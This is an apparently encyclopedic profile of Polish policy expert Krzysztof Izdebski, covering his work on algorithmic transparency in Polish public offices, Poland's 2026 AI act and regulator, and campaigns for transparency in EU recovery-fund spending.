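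Several of these mechanisms concern systems that learn from data, but most of the Polish tools in the surveys followed fixed rules, and the brief's examples are mostly foreign. Its reasoning about data still applies to Świdnik, where records from schools, nurseries and the social assistance centre are more likely to expose a family with children or a household on benefits than a single tenant with a job. The researchers did not examine whether this happened.

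The brief's main remedy is an algorithmic impact assessment, a written check before an office uses a system. Izdebski took the questions from a Canadian form. They cover whether the decision involves discretion, whether the office can reverse its effects, how long those effects will last, and who collected the data. In the model he cites from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, the agency also discloses the system before acquiring it, invites public comment, gives outside researchers access, and lets people challenge a poor assessment. Without these additions, the office that wants the software would be the only one assessing it. He also advised municipalities to open the source code at least to outside experts and to explain systems to the people they affect. The Council of Europe later based a free online course on the webinar and the brief.

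He had made the case for such assessments a year earlier in *Do you know what your algorithms are up to*, an opinion article for Apolitical, a site for public servants. It opens with a tool in Wrocław that he described as organising "the recruitment of staff for local kindergartens". He almost certainly meant the admission of children. The complaints he quotes come from parents who were comparing results and collecting errors, the abstract of the 2019 report refers to software used to "recruit children into nurseries", and he later wrote of systems that enrol children in kindergartens. The Polish word *rekrutacja* covers both hiring and school admissions. If the tool assigned children's places, the example supports his point that officials could not explain the process to parents, but it is weaker evidence on whether the software allocated places wrongly.

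By 2022 Izdebski's emphasis had moved from secrecy to blame. *Automated (Un)accountability* (2022), his essay for the magazine Visegrad Insight, argues that officials use computer systems as an excuse to avoid responsibility for failures. It compares them to the clerk in the British comedy *Little Britain* who types on a keyboard and says that the computer says no. The surveys suggest that some officials may honestly be unable to explain a result because they have never seen how the supplier's program works. In either case, the citizen gets no reasons, and the office that bought the program is responsible for that.

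### The recommendations and the rules in late 2026

The 2019 report called on governments to provide a coordinating body, a legal framework, ethical guidelines, impact assessments, transparency clauses in software contracts, and a way for people to challenge results. Poland adopted an AI policy in January 2021, after a consultation in which ePaństwo took part. Škop and colleagues wrote that the policy incorporated some of their remarks, then corrected this to say that the government had only promised to act on them. It promised, for example, that by the end of 2023 offices would have to complete a self-assessment before introducing an AI system. ePaństwo and the Jagiellonian Club, a Polish think tank, had prepared a template for this. A March 2023 report found that the policy's commitments in this area were delayed or had not been started.

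Poland's president signed an act on AI systems in July 2026, and most of it took effect on 11 August, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026). The act supplements the EU AI Act, which applies directly in every member state, and creates a regulator, the Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence (Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji). People and organisations have been able to complain to the commission about an AI system since 28 October, and the commission has been able to inspect and impose penalties since late October. It has held its first meeting and opened recruitment for an advisory social council.

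This partly provides the coordinating body and complaints system that the authors wanted, but only for AI. The bill, the Sejm's *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), used the EU act's definition of an AI system, which excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The program that assigns judges is not AI, according to the 2023 authors, and the Świdnik tool probably isn't either. The bill also excluded the special services' national-security work, so the commission may have no authority over some of the Central Anticorruption Bureau's systems.

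The commission's early priorities also lie elsewhere. Before her appointment, its chair, Pamela Krzypkowska, announced that the first inspections would cover software that assesses emotions at work and apps that "undress" people in photographs (Rzeczpospolita, *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie*, 2026). She has since told the newspaper that people cannot shift responsibility for AI onto the technology (*Szefowa Komisji ds. AI*, 2026). This is close to Izdebski's position, though nothing suggests that she took it from him.

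The EU act's transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026). They include labelling AI-generated content and telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The surveys called for a different kind of transparency, with offices publishing what data a system uses, how it combines them, who is responsible and how to complain. Where the act's high-risk rules apply, public bodies must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, which is closer to Izdebski's impact assessment.

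On 16 February 2026 a Polish deputy digital affairs minister, Dariusz Standerski (2026), sent ministries draft model contract clauses for public bodies that buy, build or maintain AI systems, and gave them until 20 February to comment. The surveys had recommended transparency clauses in 2019 and, two years later, national procurement standards that would limit suppliers' use of trade secrecy. Even good clauses would not cover many of the tools in the surveys, because the clauses are for AI contracts and those tools were simpler.

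The 2023 edition's first demand for Poland was a law requiring public bodies to publish a description and the source code of any automated decision-making system, with narrow exceptions. Škop and colleagues reported that the Supreme Administrative Court had also ordered the release of the judge-assignment system's source code, but that the justice ministry had not complied by March 2023. Polish law on re-use allowed public bodies to release source code but did not require them to.

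## The Batory Foundation, EU recovery money and independent work, 2021 to 2026

Izdebski joined the Stefan Batory Foundation in November 2021, according to its annual report, *Sprawozdanie 2021* (2022). The foundation gives grants to civic organisations and runs a policy programme called ideaForum (forumIdei), which publishes analyses and proposals on public affairs. He worked in ideaForum, and *Sprawozdanie 2024* (2025) still lists him there without a leaving date. One biography gives his title as legal and policy officer, and by March 2024 he was a senior policy officer. He also worked at INPRIS and, according to Visegrad Insight, as an expert at the Open Contracting Partnership, an international organisation that promotes open data on public contracts.

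### Policy work at ideaForum

The fullest account of his views from this period is an interview in *The Rule of Law Restoration in Poland* (Krzyżanowska, 2024), given a few months after the Law and Justice party lost power. Izdebski had helped draft the foundation's bill on the Constitutional Tribunal. Part of the bill dealt with judges whom the president had appointed to posts that parliament had already filled. The rest set out how a Tribunal that protected citizens should work. The government said it would take up the draft, but Izdebski did not expect parliament to pass it unchanged, because the bill would tighten control over both of them.

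He also criticized the new government. Some prominent lawyers argued that it could bend the law to restore the rule of law. Izdebski replied that they were asking citizens to trust the government's good intentions, as Law and Justice had done. He admitted that he was not entirely consistent, since he supported some of the government's legal experiments while the president and the Tribunal could block ordinary legislation. But he called the takeover of the public media "a disgrace" and saw no plan behind it.

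He wanted to know how each proposal for dealing with the judges appointed under Law and Justice would affect people with cases in court. He said that if thousands of judges lost their posts, a divorce might take a year instead of three months. He thought judges' associations could draft laws about the courts if they did it openly, but should recognise when they were becoming an interest group. He had worked on the transparency of law-making since 2008 and did not believe a change of government would fix it.

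### How recovery money moves

Izdebski's other main subject in these years was the Recovery and Resilience Facility (RRF), the fund that the EU set up in February 2021 to help member states recover from the pandemic. The EU originally planned €672.5 billion in grants and loans, and the total was €577 billion at the end of January 2026.

Apart from an initial advance, the RRF pays a member state for meeting agreed milestones and targets, such as renovating a certain number of homes, whereas other EU funds traditionally pay against invoices. The Commission checks whether the state has met them, not what the work cost or which company did it. According to the European Court of Auditors' *RRF traceability and transparency* (2026), a state can receive its payment even if some of the spending broke EU or national rules, although it must still protect EU money.

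The money then enters the national budget. Ministries and agencies pass it to other public bodies, which hire contractors or award grants. The Commission's public database of EU spending shows only the first recipient, the member state.

The European Data Journalism Network's *Europe's post-Covid recovery plan* (2025) gives examples from France. The state purchasing agency, UGAP, ranked eighth among French recipients with €245 million, but said that the funds only passed through it. UGAP could not tell whether a customer's order was paid for with French or European money. The waterways agency, ranked ninth with €175 million, said that 250 companies had carried out its projects, but its entry in the list of recipients does not name them.

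The RRF regulation required states to collect the names of final recipients, contractors, subcontractors and their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. States had to give auditors access to this information but did not have to publish it. Transparency campaigners were therefore mostly asking for data that governments were already supposed to have.

### The coalition's two studies

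One group of these campaigners was the Open Procurement EU Coalition, which later became the Open Spending EU Coalition. It began in 2021 with nine organisations, including the ePaństwo Foundation. Karolis Granickas, who works for the Open Contracting Partnership, founded it, according to Bruegel's page about him. Izdebski was its co-lead by March 2024. His biographies don't give the date he took on the role or describe his work in it, but he told Krzyżanowska that he worked a good deal with the Commission in Brussels.

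In June 2021 the coalition published its first analysis, the Open Procurement EU Coalition's *The need for transparency over Europe's Recovery and Resilience Facility*. Researchers read the 22 national recovery plans available by the end of May and looked for six commitments:

- to publish information on RRF spending without waiting for requests
- to publish it as open data
- to put it on a single website
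- to name the final recipients
- to publish reports sent to the Commission
- to publish audit reports

Each explicit commitment earned one point. Sweden scored highest, with four, and six countries, including Poland, scored zero. No plan included a commitment to open data, and 20 of the 22 included no commitment to name recipients.

The share of countries that promised to publish some information is 68 percent in the report's text and 73 percent in its scorecard, while the press release counts seven countries with no commitments. The discrepancy seems to be due to Slovenia, which has two points in the scorecard and none in the press release. A larger weakness is that the analysis scored promises rather than actual publication. The coalition acknowledged that a country might publish the data under its ordinary rules without mentioning this in its plan.

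The coalition later carried out a pilot study of what countries published, working with ten Central and Eastern European organisations, according to Transparency International Estonia's *New report shows*, an undated announcement that looks back on the RRF's first two years. The researchers compared the available data with the coalition's recommended standard and checked whether the data were complete, timely, easy to find and machine-readable. On average, countries published just under 60 percent of the recommended information.

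The two studies give quite different pictures of some countries:

| Country | Commitments in its 2021 plan (out of 6) | Share of recommended data published in the pilot study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bulgaria | 3 | about 80% |
| Lithuania | 1 | about 80% |
| Romania | 3 | about 30% |
| Czechia | 2 | about 30% |

Romania had promised more than almost any other country and published little, while Lithuania did the reverse. The pilot is therefore the better guide to practice, although its percentages depend on what the coalition chose to include in its standard. Poland's zero in 2021 is likewise a poor guide to what the country later published.

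Izdebski's role in either study is not documented. Access Info Europe (2021) reported that its team carried out the first analysis with the coalition's partners. Neither that report nor the Estonian announcement mentions him.

### What Izdebski asked for

In *Recovery and Resilience Funds*, published in December 2021, Izdebski blamed the European Commission for failing to ensure that spending was transparent. The Commission had left each government to decide how far citizens could track the money, and he doubted that governments would see a reason to do more than the minimum. Many people also saw extra reporting as a bureaucratic burden in a fund meant to reward reforms.

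The Commission held that member states' own control systems were the main safeguard for the EU's money. This fits a fund that pays for results, since Brussels can hardly check every contract in 27 countries. But national controls mostly involve officials and auditors, and they do not let a journalist see who won a contract. The Commission could have supported national control and still asked for a common standard of publication.

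In June 2022, soon after the EU accepted Poland's plan, Izdebski wrote about the Polish government for the news site Notes from Poland. Poland was due to receive almost €36 billion, with no advance payment. He wrote that paying countries only after they had met their milestones, though it might look like a strong safeguard, meant that the Commission focused more on the milestones than on the spending, which it would audit only occasionally.

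Poland already published data on public procurement and was preparing a register of public bodies' contracts that would state the source of funding. His main request was that each entry name the recovery plan, and ideally the specific action within it, instead of just "European funds". With this information in an open format, journalists could check whether the same companies kept winning contracts. He wanted similar labels for grant competitions, but preferred a single database of recipients like those he said Portugal and Lithuania had created.

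Izdebski expected the government to delay the register from July 2022 to January 2023 and to raise the threshold for including a contract from 500 to 5,000 zloty. The higher threshold would leave out many small purchases, though probably not much of the recovery money.

He also asked for people outside government to have a say in the reforms. He suggested that ministries could set up working groups for particular reforms, as well as a committee to monitor the whole plan, and hold meetings online so that local environmental groups could join. In Croatia, he wrote, the authorities invited non-governmental organisations to help prepare calls for tenders. He also supported his argument with one of Poland's own milestones, which required the country to limit fast-track law-making and to add impact assessments to bills from members of parliament.

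Izdebski wrote that all this needed only political will, not much money or work. That was probably too optimistic, because adding a funding label to a contract is cheap if the buyer knows where the money came from, but UGAP said it often did not know. As in his 2016 paper on freedom of information, he had no estimate of what the extra work would cost.

By May 2023 he was also writing about corruption. In *Unsynchronised Europe* (Izdebski 2023), he wrote that Hungary and Poland were still trying to obtain money the EU had withheld over the rule of law, while some countries with access to theirs suffered systemic corruption because of poor reporting. In March 2025 the European Data Journalism Network cited 206 open investigations by the European Public Prosecutor's Office into recovery money, involving €1.8 billion, but wrote that no large-scale case had come to light. Open investigations cannot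 establish that corruption is systemic, and missing data make the claim harder to prove or disprove.

### The 100 largest recipients

In 2023, two years after the fund began, the EU amended the RRF regulation. Each member state now had to publish the names of its 100 largest final recipients, how much each had received and for which measures. The European Ombudsman wanted the Commission to encourage states to name all recipients, and the Commission told states they could name more than 100.

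The European Court of Auditors examined the lists in ten countries, not including Poland, and published its report on 6 May 2026. On average, slightly more than half of the recipients were public bodies, and they received over 80 percent of the money. When a ministry pays a company to build something, the ministry counts as the final recipient under the rules, so the company is not listed. In France, five intermediaries accounted for €3.6 billion of the €8.3 billion on the list.

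Bulgaria showed that a state could publish more. Its list shows €22.6 million paid to the national Electricity System Operator, and its public portal shows that the operator had contracts worth €131.3 million with 113 contractors. The coalition had asked for information on contractors and subcontractors in 2021, so the new duty met only a small part of its demand.

The auditors also wanted the Commission to collect data on actual costs. They looked at 19 completed measures in four countries and found that 15 had cost less than the estimates used to set the funding. If this continued, a country could receive noticeably more than it spent. But the sample was small, and other measures still under way were running over budget.

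The Commission rejected the recommendations. It said the regulation "already strikes a balance between enhanced transparency and minimising administrative burdens", according to The Brussels Times' *EU auditors decry lack of transparency in funding of pandemic recovery fund*. Eight of the ten countries already collected recipients' and contractors' names systematically, so publication would have added much less work for them than for France, which could not give the auditors the names of final recipients for three of five measures.

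The RRF's implementation period ended in August 2026, but the argument now matters for the EU budget that starts in 2028. *ECA Unsatisfied with Transparency and Traceability in RRF* (Wahl, 2026) reports that negotiators are considering using the same payment model more widely. The auditors want the new rules to require publication down to contractor level.

### Advisory roles and position in late 2026

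A biography online in 2025 describes Izdebski as an independent legal and policy expert who works regularly with the Batory Foundation and the Open Spending EU Coalition. He has also joined the foundation's Management Board, but the year is unclear. The foundation's financial statement, *Sprawozdanie Finansowe 2024* (2026), dates his seat from 1 July 2024, while its *Sprawozdanie 2025* (2026) lists him "from July", which suggests July 2025.

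Board members can also work independently. Szymon Gutkowski, for example, runs an advertising agency. The annual report for 2025, published in June 2026, is the latest evidence that Izdebski is on the board, and there is no sign that he has left since.

He sits on the advisory boards of the Osiatyński Archive, which documents the rule of law in Poland, and the Consul Democracy Foundation, which supports free software that public authorities use for consultations and participatory budgets. He has also belonged to an OECD network on new forms of citizen participation, according to a conference biography.

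Visegrad Insight made him a Marcin Król Fellow for 2021/2022 and credited him as one on his articles of December 2021 and May 2023. He has also held a Marshall Memorial Fellowship and a fellowship from Recharging Advocacy for Rights in Europe, a programme for human rights advocates, but his biographies don't give dates for either.

There is little public record of his views on AI since the 2023 survey. His biographies list no later work specifically on AI, though one mentions a recent publication, *The Digital Battlefield for Democratic Principles*, without giving its date or describing its argument.
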